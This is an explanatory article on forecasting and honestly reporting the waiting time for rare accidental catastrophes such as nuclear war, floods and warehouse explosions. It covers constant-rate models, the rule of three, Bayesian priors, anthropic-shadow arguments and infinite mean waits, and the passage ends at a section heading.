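# Forecasting the waiting time for rare accidental catastrophes and reporting it honestly

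## What is a waiting-time forecast?

A waiting-time forecast estimates how long it will be until the next accident of a stated kind, expressed as a probability distribution over possible dates. Engineers make such forecasts for reactor meltdowns, hydrologists for floods, and a few analysts for nuclear war. The basic mathematics is the same as for burst pipes or car crashes, but rare catastrophes have few or no recorded cases. Forecasts of them therefore depend heavily on assumptions, and careless wording can make a sound calculation misleading.

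Suppose that a country stores fertiliser in 100 large warehouses, and that explosions killing at least ten people happen there once every 50 years on average. The *rate* is the expected number of accidents per unit of exposure, here 1/50 or 0.02 per year. The *exposure* is the amount of activity in which an accident could have happened. For the whole country, it can be measured in calendar years or in warehouse-years. Each calendar year contains 100 warehouse-years, so the same rate is 1 in 5,000 per warehouse-year. The rate per warehouse-year is more useful if the country builds another 100 similar warehouses, because it stays the same while the national rate doubles to 1 in 25 per year. The *waiting time* is the time from now until the next explosion, and the *severity* is the size of an explosion, measured in deaths or money.

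The unit of exposure can change how safe a record looks. Martin Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a chapter on the risk of nuclear war, notes that the supersonic Concorde had no fatalities before its crash in July 2000. That one crash turned it, statistically, from the safest airliner into the most dangerous, because Concordes had made so few flights. Convenience also affects the choice of unit. Frees observes in *Frequency and Severity Models* that miles driven would measure a motorist's exposure better than years of cover, but an insurer cannot know the mileage when it issues the policy, and the motorist could misstate it.

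### The constant-rate model

The simplest forecast rests on the assumption that accidents occur independently of one another at a fixed rate, written λ. Statisticians call this a Poisson process. To find the chance of getting through *t* years without an accident, cut the period into *n* equal slices, each so short that two accidents in one slice are practically impossible. The chance of an accident in any slice is then λt/n, and the chance of a quiet slice is 1 − λt/n. Independence allows the slices to be multiplied together, which gives (1 − λt/n)ⁿ for a period with no accident at all. As the slices shrink and their number grows, this expression approaches

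P(waiting time > t) = exp(−λt).

This is the survival probability, and a waiting time that follows it has an *exponential distribution*. The mean wait is the area under the survival curve, which is 1/λ. The median wait is the time by which the accident is as likely as not to have happened. Setting exp(−λt) equal to one half gives a median of ln 2/λ, or about 0.693/λ. NIST's *Exponential*, a page in the American standards agency's handbook for engineers, lists the same formulas and adds that no other distribution has a constant failure rate.

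For the warehouses, with λ = 0.02, the formula gives these figures:

| Years from now | Chance of an explosion by then | Chance that the next explosion falls in that very year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1.98% |
| 10 | 18% | 1.65% |
| 35 | 50% | 1.00% |
| 50 | 63% | 0.74% |
| 100 | 86% | 0.27% |
| 150 | 95% | 0.10% |

The median wait is about 35 years and the mean is 50. They differ because a wait cannot be shorter than zero but can last a century or two, and the few very long waits pull the mean up. The explosion therefore has a 63% chance of happening within 50 years. Even when the rate is known exactly, the middle 90% of waits range from two and a half years to 150.

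The *return period* is one divided by the yearly rate. It is the figure behind "once in 50 years", which many people hear as a timetable. Hydrologists usually start from the yearly probability. The Hydrologic Frequency Analysis Work Group's *Bulletin 17-B Guidelines for Determining Flood Frequency Frequently Asked Questions* (2002), a federal guide to American flood statistics, defines the return period as the average time between events and equates it with the reciprocal of the yearly probability. The return period is also the expected wait from today, whether or not this year had a flood. For rare events, the rate and the probability give nearly the same return period. A rate of 0.02 explosions a year gives 50 years, and the corresponding 1.98% chance of at least one explosion in a year gives 50.5 years. The difference is larger for common events. An event that happens twice a year on average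 has a rate of 2 but an 86% chance of happening at least once in a year.

Few real hazards keep a constant rate for long. NIST recommends the exponential model for the middle of a product's life, after the early failures and before wear sets in, and notes that a changing rate can be approximated by a series of short periods, each with a constant rate. A dam or a new suburb can alter how often a river floods, according to USGS's *100 year flood*, and the old return period then no longer applies. Nuclear war is a harder case. Hellman estimates that the worst month of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis probably held more than 10% of all the risk of nuclear war in 66 years, though it made up only 0.13% of the time, which is nearly eighty times the average rate. He still uses a constant rate, because nobody knows when the next such month will come. This is a fair defence for a forecast that covers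 decades, but a poor one for a forecast made during a crisis, when the forecaster knows that the rate is above average.

### Why the next year is the likeliest

The right-hand column of the table shows that, even with a return period of 50 years, the most likely single year for the next catastrophe is always the coming one, which surprises most people. The online post *a poisson process paradox* quotes a riddle by Steven Pinker illustrating this. Lightning strikes a house at random about once a month, and it struck today, a Monday. The most likely day for the next strike is Tuesday, with a chance of about 3%. For the next strike to fall on Wednesday, lightning must miss the house on Tuesday and then strike on Wednesday, which has a chance of 0.97 × 0.03, or about 2.9%. Each later day is less likely still, because it requires one more day without a strike.

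For the warehouses the decline is slower, from 1.98% for the first year to 1.94% for the second. Next year is therefore the most likely year for the explosion, but the country still has a 98% chance of getting through it without one, so the peak of the distribution gives almost no information about the length of the wait.

### Frequency and severity

So far the forecast covers only when the next accident will happen. Actuaries, who price insurance, treat how bad it will be as a separate question. The actuarial textbook *Basic Ratemaking* (Werner and Modlin, 2016) defines frequency as claims divided by exposures, or insured units, and severity as losses divided by claims. In its example, 2,000,000 insured units produce 100,000 claims that cost $300 million. The frequency is 5% and the severity is $3,000. Multiplying them gives the expected loss per unit, $150, called the pure premium.

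One reason to model frequency and severity separately is that the same cause can push them in opposite directions. In Frees's example, collisions are more frequent but less costly on crowded city streets than on open country roads. A model of total losses alone would not distinguish the two effects. Frequency and severity can still be related when modeled separately, since the severity model can depend on the number of claims.

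Multiplying probability by consequence gives an average loss, which is useful to an insurer with two million policies because its yearly bill will be close to that average. The average is much less useful for a single catastrophe. If a warehouse explosion had a 2% chance of happening each year and killed 100 people on average, the expected toll would be two deaths a year, the same as for a hazard that kills exactly two people every year. The engineers Kaplan and Garrick (1981) objected to the formula "probability times consequence" for this reason in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. They preferred to define risk as probability *and* consequence, and wanted a curve showing the chance of exceeding each level of damage.

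Such a curve also gives waiting times for accidents of different sizes. The rate of explosions of at least a given size is the overall rate multiplied by the share of explosions that reach that size. If the overall rate is 1 in 50 per year and one explosion in ten kills 100 people or more, the rate of explosions that deadly is 1 in 500 per year, and the median wait for one is about 350 years.

The average severity can be infinite. Suppose the share of explosions that kill at least *x* people is 10/x, so one in ten kills at least 100 and one in a hundred kills at least 1,000. Each tenfold increase in size then adds the same amount to the mean, which grows without limit unless something, such as the size of the nearest town, limits the death toll. Such a distribution has a *heavy tail*, meaning that the probability of larger values falls so slowly that extreme values dominate the mean or make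 it infinite. The exponential distribution does not have a heavy tail, because every further 50 years of waiting divides the survival probability by the same factor, about 2.7. However, a waiting time can have a heavy tail if the rate itself is uncertain.

### A probability needs a period

Hellman refuses to write "the probability of a nuclear war" because he thinks the phrase "makes no sense" without a stated period. Under the survival formula, with any rate above zero, the chance of an accident approaches 100% as the period grows and 0% as it shrinks, so a percentage without a period could describe almost any level of danger.

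His own estimate for a major nuclear war is on the order of 1% per year, meaning anything from a third of a percent to 3%. Over the 85 years that a child born today can expect to live, a yearly risk of 1% gives a 57% chance of such a war, and the full range gives 25% to 92%. Someone told only "one percent" and someone told only "more likely than not" would be unlikely to realize that they had heard the same forecast.

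Insurers seldom have to choose the period a forecast covers, because the contract sets it. *Introduction to Loss Data Analytics*, an open textbook, describes most non-life policies as lasting six months or a year, and the model covers that one term. Homeowners do have to choose a period. A flood with a 1% chance in any year has a 26% chance of happening at least once during a 30-year mortgage, according to the hydrologists' table.

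The yearly rate is λ = −ln(1 − p)/t, where *p* is the chance of at least one explosion in *t* years. For the warehouses, a 63% chance over 50 years gives a rate of 2% per year. Dividing 63% by 50 gives only 1.3%, because a period with several explosions counts only once towards the 63%.

### Chance in the date and ignorance of the rate

Even someone who knew the exact rate of warehouse explosions could not predict the year of the next one. Risk analysts call this *aleatory* uncertainty. In practice nobody knows the exact rate, and uncertainty about the rate itself is called *epistemic*. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) illustrates both with a missile-warning detector. Tests can establish how often the detector gives false alarms, but whether it will give one on a particular day is still a matter of chance. More study usually reduces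 epistemic uncertainty, but it can also increase it by revealing a source of error that nobody had considered.

The uncertainty in an estimated rate depends largely on how much data it is based on. NRC's *Uncertainty and Uncertainties*, a lecture from the American nuclear regulator, gives failure counts for reactor parts. Explosive valves failed 3 times in 713 trials, and emergency diesel generators 214 times in 75,452. The raw failure rates are similar, 0.42% and 0.28%, but one more failure would have raised the valve rate by a third and barely changed the generator rate.

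A one-year forecast can completely hide uncertainty about the rate. Two forecasters might both put the chance of a warehouse explosion next year at 2%, though one is sure of the rate and the other thinks it equally likely to be 3.9% or 0.1% per year, which averages to 2%. Over 50 years, the first forecaster gives a 63% chance of at least one explosion and the second only 45%, because the second thinks there is a 50% chance that the warehouses are very safe and will stay so.

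Some experts doubt that a one-off event has a usable probability. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022), the engineer Alon Orlitsky argued that prediction is impossible for an event such as nuclear war, which either happens or does not. He contrasted it with terrorist attacks across some 12,000 cities, where a forecaster can compare many predictions with many outcomes. He added that Hellman and the internet pioneer Vinton Cerf could not agree on whether nuclear war has a probability. Their disagreement proves little. Having no outcomes to check against makes a probability harder to trust, but it doesn't make the probability meaningless. Kaplan and Garrick had already defined probability as a degree of belief, keeping the word "frequency" for the results of repeated trials. They calibrated degrees of belief against a lottery.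 Giving an event a probability of 0.632 means being as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 1 to 632 from a well-mixed basket of 1,000. Under this definition, a forecaster can give a probability, rightly or wrongly, for something that has never happened.

### What counts as the accident

A catastrophe is accidental when nobody intended the harm, even if people's deliberate acts helped cause it. A worker who silences a faulty alarm in a fertiliser warehouse may cause an accident, but a fire set there by a saboteur is not one. The distinction affects the mathematics because a saboteur picks the moment and adapts to the defences, which makes a fixed rate and independent events much harder to assume. The NRC lecture lists sabotage and terrorism among the known gaps in reactor risk studies, so readers should not assume that a meltdown rate from such a study covers attacks.

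A nuclear war can be hard to classify as accidental or deliberate. According to a crew member's account that Hellman cites, a Soviet submarine captain ordered his men to arm a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban crisis because he believed war might already have begun, and another officer talked him out of it. Had he fired, he would have acted deliberately but on a mistaken belief. A forecaster of accidental nuclear war has to decide whether to count such cases. Hellman's 1% covers major nuclear wars from every cause, so it is not the rate of accidental war alone.

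Routine choices about what to count can change the total just as much. A resident quoted in the hydrologists' guide was shocked that a government study listed only one flood for a year in which the river had flooded the town twice. The engineers were counting only the largest flood of each year, which lets them estimate the chance that a year will have a flood but not how many it will have. Hellman also has to choose a starting date for the era of nuclear deterrence. He uses 1955, when both superpowers had thousands of warheads, and says a slightly different year would not change his argument.

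A forecaster has to settle all of this before looking at the record. One who sets the threshold at ten deaths after noticing an explosion that killed nine has removed a case from the count, and with only two or three cases in the record, one removal changes the rate a great deal. When there are no cases yet, most of the forecaster's effort goes into describing the event. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) apply the insurers' model of frequency and severity to catastrophes caused by advanced AI, and find that it cannot be used until someone has specified what could go wrong. They propose that one team write detailed accident scenarios and that insurance underwriters, working independently of that team, then estimate the probability and loss of each.

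## How is the rate of an accident estimated when it has happened seldom or never?

The simplest estimate of a rate is the number of accidents divided by the exposure. Two explosions in 100 years give 0.02 per year. With no accidents on record, the same division gives zero, which some people take literally. *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data* (Breitung and Maes, 2015) describes a 2013 broadcast on the Canadian network CBC in which a speaker called the safety of certain gas pipeline joints "absolute" because nobody had ever reported a failure there.

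A rate of zero best fits a record with no accidents. For a record of *T* quiet years, the survival probability exp(−λT), which statisticians call the *likelihood* of the rate λ, is 100% when λ is zero and falls as λ rises. But low rates fit almost as well as zero. A country that averages one warehouse explosion every 1,000 years has a 97% chance of going 30 years without one. Even fairly common events can fail to appear for a while. In an example from the statistician Mehdi Razzaghi, an event with a 5% chance on each trial has a 36% chance of not appearing in 20 trials.

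### The rule of three

A clean record cannot prove that the rate is zero, but it can rule out high rates. To find the limit, look for the rate at which a record this clean would turn up only 5% of the time:

exp(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = −ln 0.05/T = 2.996/T, or about 3/T.

The *rule of three* puts a 95% upper limit of about 3/n per year on the rate of an accident that has not happened in n years. A country with 100 warehouses and no explosion in 30 years can put an upper limit of 3/30 on its yearly rate, or one explosion every ten years. Per warehouse-year, the limit is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. For separate trials, such as operations on patients, solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p gives nearly the same limit, 3/n, once there are more than about 30 trials. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urges doctors to remember the rule whenever a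 journal reports a complication rate of zero.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained the rule of three to doctors in 1983 with the example of a contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new one had caused none in its first 167 patients. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk is no more than 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old one. The clean record is weak evidence that the new agent is safer, because the old agent would also have had a 78% chance of causing no serious reaction in 167 patients.

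The 95% means that if the true rate were at or above the limit, the chance of a record with no accidents would be 5% or less. It is easy to misread as a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit. To calculate that probability, a forecaster also needs to judge how plausible different rates were before seeing the record.

### Waits that have not ended

The 30 quiet years in the warehouse example are a *censored interval*, a wait that has not ended yet, so that only its minimum length is known. A wait that ended in an accident after *t* years contributes λ·exp(−λt) to the likelihood, and one that is still running after *t* years contributes exp(−λt). Multiplying the contributions of *k* finished waits and any number of unfinished ones gives

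λᵏ·exp(−λT),

where *T* is the total length of all the waits. This expression is largest at λ = k/T. Unfinished waits therefore add to the exposure without adding to the accidents.

Leaving out countries that have not yet had an accident makes accidents look too frequent. Suppose that three countries had their first warehouse explosion after 10, 20 and 30 years, and that two others have gone 60 years without one. Counting only the first three countries gives three explosions in 60 years, or one every 20 years. Counting all five gives three explosions in 180 years, or one every 60 years. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) describes a related mistake in judging forecasts of events that have no fixed date. Events that have already happened are disproportionately ones that came early, so anyone who checks forecasts against those alone will conclude that events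 tend to happen sooner than expected. The paper finds this bias in data from the forecasting website Metaculus and describes it as easy to eliminate.

### Seventy years without nuclear use

The pharmacologist David Colquhoun applied the same reasoning to nuclear weapons 70 years after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He counted the two bombs as one event and assumed a constant rate λ, so the probability of 70 years without another event is exp(−70/μ), where μ = 1/λ is the mean interval between events. His 95% confidence interval for μ runs from 19 years, where this probability is 0.025, to 2,765 years, where it is 0.975.

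His colleague Alan Hawkes, a probabilist, suggested a one-sided version. The best-fitting rate is zero, so the best-fitting mean interval is infinite, and only a lower limit makes sense. If the mean interval is μ, the probability of 70 quiet years is exp(−70/μ), and setting this to 0.05 gives a lower limit of 23.4 years. Inverting the rule of three gives nearly the same limit, 70/3, or 23.3 years. Each further quiet year raises the limit by only a third of a year.

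Colquhoun warned that the time until the next bomb could be "as little as 20 years". This treats a lower confidence limit as a forecast and confuses the mean interval between explosions with the wait for the next one. If the rate is above zero, the next bomb could explode next week. If the mean interval were 19 years, the median wait would be about 13 years, as Colquhoun also calculates. But he got 19 years by looking for a mean interval that fits the record badly, one with which a quiet period of 70 years would occur only one time in 40. With a mean of 2,765 years, such a period would occur 39 times in 40, and the median wait would be about 1,900 years. The calculation gives no reason to emphasize the shorter mean and ignore the longer one.

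His main conclusion, that we can learn very little from the record about when the next bomb will explode, is sounder. He was answering politicians who cite the decades without nuclear war as proof that deterrence works. The record is compatible with a mean interval of 25 years or of 25,000. We have even less evidence about accidental nuclear war, because the United States dropped both bombs deliberately and there is no first accident to count from. Starting in 1955, as Hellman does, would shorten Colquhoun's record to 60 years and lower Hawkes's limit to 20 years.

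### Combining the record with a prior

To say how probable each rate is, a forecaster has to start with a *prior distribution*, which describes how plausible the different rates seemed before the record came in. Multiplying it by the likelihood gives the *posterior distribution*, the spread of rates that remain plausible afterwards. The most convenient prior for a constant rate is a gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to λᵃ⁻¹·exp(−bλ) and whose mean is a/b. After *k* accidents in *T* years, the multiplication gives

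λᵃ⁻¹·exp(−bλ) × λᵏ·exp(−λT) = λᵃ⁺ᵏ⁻¹·exp(−(b + T)λ).

This is another gamma distribution, with *a + k* in place of *a* and *b + T* in place of *b*, so its mean is (a + k)/(b + T). The prior therefore has the same effect as an earlier record of *a* accidents in *b* years added to the real one.

Forecasters who want the prior to have little influence set *b* to zero, but they still have to choose *a*. The *uniform prior* (*a* = 1) treats all rates as equally plausible. Jeffreys designed the *Jeffreys prior* (*a* = ½) to give the same answer whether the forecaster works with rates or with mean intervals. The table shows what each implies for a record of 100 years, in accidents per century.

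| Accidents in 100 years | Mean rate, uniform prior | Mean rate, Jeffreys prior | 95% upper limit, uniform prior | 95% upper limit, Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 11.0 | 10.5 | 17.0 | 16.3 |

With no accidents, the mean rate under the uniform prior is twice the mean under the other prior. It is a third higher after one accident, a fifth higher after two, and only 5% higher after ten. The uniform prior's upper limit for zero accidents is exactly the rule of three, so a forecaster who accepts that prior can say that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit. The same posterior also determines the predictive distribution of the waiting time, which has a heavy tail.

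Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) object to such all-purpose priors in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. For the contrast agent, they find that commonly used priors put the 95% upper limit anywhere from almost zero to 1.8%. With only ten patients, the top of the range would be 24%. They argue that a prior cannot be neutral if replacing it with another supposedly neutral one changes the answer this much. Before any data are seen, the symmetric priors they tested also assign a 50% probability to the agent harming more than half of all patients, which no radiologist would believe.

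They recommend using what is already known. For the new agent, they take the old agent's risk of 0.15% as the prior mean and assume a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the mean falls to 0.022% and the upper limit to 0.11%, far below the 1.8% from the rule of three. But the curve they fitted to those two judgments also implies about a 50% chance that the new agent's risk is below one in 500 million, which is hard to believe of a drug whose predecessor harmed one patient in 670. This assumption explains why so few patients could lower the mean so much. Anyone who fits a prior to one or two judgments should check what else it implies.

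Their other example shows how a cautious-looking limit can mislead. A screening programme for rare metabolic disorders had produced about 13,000 correct negatives when it returned its first positive, for Casey, the newborn daughter of one of the authors. The disorder affects one baby in 250,000, so the chance that Casey had it depended on how often the test gave false positives. Using the rule of three's upper limit of 3/13,000 for that rate implies a chance of about 2% that she was ill. The authors instead used a prior equivalent to having seen one false positive in 1,000 tests. Combined with the screening results, it gives a mean false-positive rate of 1 in 14,000 and a chance of about 5% that she was ill. Overstating the false-positive rate makes a real illness look less likely. The authors conclude that an analyst should candidly report the whole posterior distribution instead of choosing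 a pessimistic number at the start.

Vague caution can distort a prior in the same way if a forecaster treats not knowing an event's rate as a reason to think it is common. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal imagines a friend who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and, out of modesty, puts the chance of a giant Yellowstone eruption in the next 50 years at 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

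### A single figure for a clean record

Engineers often need a single number for the rate to put into a larger calculation, and the literature offers many ways to estimate it. *What To Do When Nothing Has Happened*, a summary of a 2011 article by Raymond Freeman, reports that he found 13 ways to assign a frequency to an industrial disaster that has never occurred. Bailey (1997), in *Estimation from Zero-Failure Data*, examines a method from explosives testing that chooses the rate that gives a 50% chance of seeing no failures. Quigley and Revie (2011), in *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events*, minimize the worst expected error and arrive at an estimate of roughly 0.4 divided by the number of trials. They consider the standard methods too pessimistic. The table applies several of these estimates to a century without accidents.

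| Estimate | Formula | Return period | Chance of a clean century at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit | 0 | infinite | 100% |
| Quigley and Revie | 0.4/T | 250 years | 67% |
| Mean, Jeffreys prior | 0.5/T | 200 years | 61% |
| Bailey | 0.69/T | 144 years | 50% |
| Mean, uniform prior | 1/T | 100 years | 37% |
| Rule of three | 3/T | 33 years | 5% |

The rule of three was designed to give an upper limit, so it is unsuitable as a best guess. Using it as one also causes problems when estimates for several components are combined. Quigley, Revie and Dawson point out in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* that multiplying upper limits together compounds their pessimism, so the result is no longer a 95% limit.

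Their formula can give a lower risk even when there is little evidence that the risk fell. In one of their examples, a hospital had two complications in 500 insertions of feeding tubes, a risk of 0.4%. It then had a radiologist check each tube, and the next 125 insertions had no complications. The formula puts the new risk at 0.32%, and the authors conclude that the change reduced the risk. But if the check had made no difference, there would still have been a 61% chance of no complications in 125 insertions. The estimate may be a reasonable guess at the new risk, but it is hardly evidence that the radiologist helped.

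### Choosing the exposure and the reference class

All of these formulas divide by the exposure, so an error in the exposure produces an error in the rate. Suppose that only ten of the country's 100 warehouses hold a type of fertiliser that can explode. Counting all 100 over the 30 accident-free years gives 3,000 warehouse-years and an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 per year for each warehouse. Only 300 of those warehouse-years are relevant, so the upper limit for each of the ten dangerous warehouses should be ten times higher, at 1 in 100 per year.

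The estimate also depends on when the record starts. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, treat humanity's survival as one censored interval. Starting with *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years ago, they find that the annual chance of natural extinction is probably below 1 in 87,000. Starting with the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, they get less than 1 in 870,000. The longer record is better evidence only if early hominins faced much the same hazards as people do now. Neither figure applies to nuclear war or other dangers that people have created.

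A longer record can also be less complete. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 51 wars, famines, epidemics and other events since 1500 that killed at least 0.1% of humanity, or about one a decade. Going back to the year 0 brings the count to 80, or one every 25 years. The author suspects much of the difference comes from poor records of earlier disasters. Raising the threshold to 1% of humanity killed within a decade lowers the rate since 1500 to about 2% per year. For a threshold of 10%, the essay puts the rate at 0.2% per year.

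When an accident has never happened, a forecaster can base the prior on similar cases. In *Zero failure data*, Atwood and Vaurio (2014) say that data from similar equipment often give more accurate results than a noninformative prior. If a neighbouring country has had two explosions in 100 years, a forecaster can add its record to 30 years without an explosion at home, which gives a rate of 2/130 per year, or one explosion every 65 years. A forecaster who considers the neighbour only half as relevant can count its record as one explosion in 50 years, which gives 1/80 per year. The home record can't show how similar the two countries are. For very rare events, Gelman (2005) recommends another method, which is to estimate the rate of more common precursors and model the step from them to the event.

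### Can survivors learn from their own survival?

An accident that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it, so every observer who looks back will find a history without one, however dangerous the world is. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that historical records therefore understate the risk of such events.

In an example from "Anthropic Shadow", a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. An eruption with survivors then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and no eruption has a probability of 0.5. Among the histories that still contain people, one in eleven (0.05/0.55) includes an eruption. The true probability of an eruption is 5.5 times as high. This factor grows without limit as the chance of survival approaches zero, and the paper concludes that nobody should trust a historical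 estimate for an event that would certainly kill everyone. It therefore rejects a well-known argument that particle colliders are safe because the Earth and the Moon have survived billions of years of more energetic collisions with cosmic rays.

Thomas (2024) replies in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that this calculation omits some of the evidence. Survivors should expect to find fewer past eruptions than the true rate would suggest, but their survival is also evidence that eruptions are rare. He shows that the two effects cancel, so the observed frequency is a good guide to the true rate when the record is long.

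A numerical example shows the cancellation. Suppose that survivors look back on eleven periods, find one eruption, and must choose between a true probability of 50% per period and one of 1 in 11. Among histories with survivors, a single eruption is about four times as likely at the higher probability, which is the effect that Ćirković and his co-authors describe. But surviving all eleven periods is about 280 times as likely at the lower probability. Together, the two pieces of evidence favour 1 in 11 by a factor of about 72. A Martian who was never in danger and watched through a telescope would get the same factor. Thomas uses a similar Martian to argue that people on Earth should draw the same conclusion from the same facts.

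Researchers disagree about whether people may treat their own existence as evidence of how often catastrophes happen. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) say in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* that even if cosmic catastrophes were very frequent, we should expect to find ourselves on a planet that had escaped them. Reed applies similar reasoning to nuclear war in *Nuclear Fine-Tuning and the Illusion of Teleology*. If there are many worlds, some will avoid nuclear war whatever the risk, so our having avoided it would not show that the risk was low.

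The online essay *Against Anthropic Shadow* answers with a game of Russian roulette. A player picks at random between a gun that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. A player who survives the first pull of the trigger and has to play again should keep the same gun, even though a dead player could not have made that choice. The essay concedes that an anthropic shadow could appear if there are many inhabited planets, but only if people compare themselves solely with observers at the same point in their own planet's history. It argues that there is no good reason to choose that group.

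Survival is informative in the roulette game because the player does not know whether the revolver is loaded. *Datasets that change the odds you exist* contrasts two similar games. In one, a player who survives can conclude that the revolver is empty. In the other, every revolver has bullets in half of its chambers, so the player learns nothing from surviving about the danger of the next shot. A forecaster who does not know the yearly rate of nuclear war is much more like the first player, so they should count the decades without one since 1945 as evidence of a lower rate.

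Thomas's argument is stronger, although his conclusion depends on a disputed rule about how people should reason when they do not know which observer they are. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors tried to measure how large the bias could be if Thomas were wrong. In their simplest model, where the ability to study one's own past arises by chance at a constant rate, their upper limits rise by less than a factor of two. The bias becomes severe only if that ability takes a long and nearly fixed time to develop, which they consider implausible.

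The question does not arise for most accidents, because a warehouse explosion or a reactor meltdown leaves plenty of people to record it. Ordinary survivorship bias is a more common danger. Thomas gives the example of a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. An inspector would make the same mistake by visiting only the warehouses still standing to estimate the rate of warehouse explosions.

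## Why can the mean waiting time be infinite when the median is decades?

A record without accidents leaves very low accident rates plausible. At those rates the wait would last thousands or millions of years, and even a small probability of such waits can make the average infinite. The median depends only on when the chance that an accident has happened reaches one half, so it stays the same whether the longest waits last a thousand years or a billion.

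Accidental nuclear war has not happened in the 81 years since 1945. The figures below also apply to nuclear attacks of any kind if the forecaster excludes the two bombings of 1945. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, recommend excluding any event that marks the start of the record, because the record was certain to contain it.

### Averaging over the plausible rates

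If the forecaster knew the rate λ, the chance of getting through *t* more years would be exp(−λt). When the rate is uncertain, the forecaster averages this chance over all rates, weighting each by its posterior probability. Let *a* and *b* now stand for the shape and exposure of the gamma posterior, after the record has come in. Its density is

bᵃ·λᵃ⁻¹·exp(−bλ)/Γ(a),

where Γ is the gamma function and the constant bᵃ/Γ(a) makes the probabilities add up to one. Multiplying by exp(−λt) changes only the exponent, from −bλ to −(b + t)λ. The area under λᵃ⁻¹·exp(−(b + t)λ) is Γ(a)/(b + t)ᵃ, so Γ(a) cancels and leaves

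P(waiting time > t) = (b/(b + t))ᵃ.

This is the survival curve of the *predictive waiting time*, which has a Lomax distribution. The mean wait is again the area under the curve, which is b/(a − 1) if *a* is greater than 1. If *a* is 1 or less, the curve falls so slowly that the area is infinite. The Society of Actuaries' *ASTAM Formula Sheet*, which calls the same distribution a Pareto, gives the mean only for *a* above 1. The median is b(2^(1/a) − 1), which is finite for any positive *a*.

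With no accidents in 81 years, *b* is 81 under both of the standard priors, the uniform (*a* = 1) and the Jeffreys (*a* = ½). The formula then gives these figures:

| | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an accident within 1 year | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Chance within 10 years | 11% | 5.7% |
| Chance within 100 years | 55% | 33% |
| 10th percentile of the wait | 9 years | 19 years |
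| Median wait | 81 years | 243 years |
| 90th percentile of the wait | 729 years | 8,019 years |
| Mean wait | infinite | infinite |

The 10th percentile is the time by which the accident has a 10% chance of having happened. The choice of prior changes the chance for the next decade by a factor of two, the median by a factor of three and the 90th percentile by a factor of eleven. This supports Winkler and colleagues' objection to all-purpose priors, especially for long waits. The starting date matters less. If we count from 1955, as Hellman does, the record shortens to 71 years and the medians to 71 and 213 years.

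### Is the infinite mean an artefact of the prior?

The mean is infinite because the true rate could be very close to zero. Under the uniform prior, there is a 7% chance that the rate is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 per year. The mean wait at those rates is 1,000 to 10,000 years, so this band adds about 180 years to the overall mean. Rates between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 are about a tenth as probable, but the waits are ten times as long, so they add about the same amount. Each further tenfold band adds nearly 190 years, and there are infinitely many bands, so the total grows without limit. The Jeffreys prior gives low rates more weight, so each further band adds about three times as much as the one before.

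A critic could object that the infinite mean shows only what the forecaster assumed, since nobody has observed any of these tiny rates. A reader's comment on the online post *An Attempted Derivation of the Lindy Effect* identifies the assumption, which is that the probability density does not fall to zero as the rate approaches zero. The mean wait is then infinite, though every percentile is finite. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) adds that the heavy tail lasts only if the rate can be arbitrarily close to zero. If the forecaster is certain that the rate is above some minimum, the tail eventually becomes exponential and the mean is finite.

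Setting such a minimum does not make the mean more useful. If a forecaster with the uniform prior rules out every rate below 1 in 10,000 per year, the mean wait is 347 years. If they rule out only rates below 1 in a million, it is 716 years. The median barely changes, from 80 years to 81. An 81-year record gives almost no evidence about which minimum is right, because a country with either rate would almost certainly have had 81 quiet years. The infinite mean does come from an assumption, as the critic says, but any finite mean would too.

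A single recorded accident makes the mean finite under both priors, because each accident adds one to the shape. If there had been one accidental nuclear war in the 81 years, the mean wait for the next would be 81 years under the uniform prior and 162 under the Jeffreys prior, with medians of 34 and 48 years. Sevilla and Erdil work through a similar case with Chilean earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more. As of 2022, the last three had struck in 2010, 2014 and 2015. They start the record at the 2010 earthquake and leave it out of the count, which gives two earthquakes in 12 years. Their prior adds nothing to either number, so the shape is 2 and the exposure is 12 years, which gives a mean wait of 12 years and a median of five.

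The mean can also be infinite because the forecaster reasonably believes that the accident may never happen. Suppose they give this a 10% chance, perhaps because countries will give up the weapons first. The mean wait is then infinite whatever they believe about the other 90%. If they use the uniform prior for that 90%, the median rises only from 81 to 101 years.

### Next year's chance and the next century's

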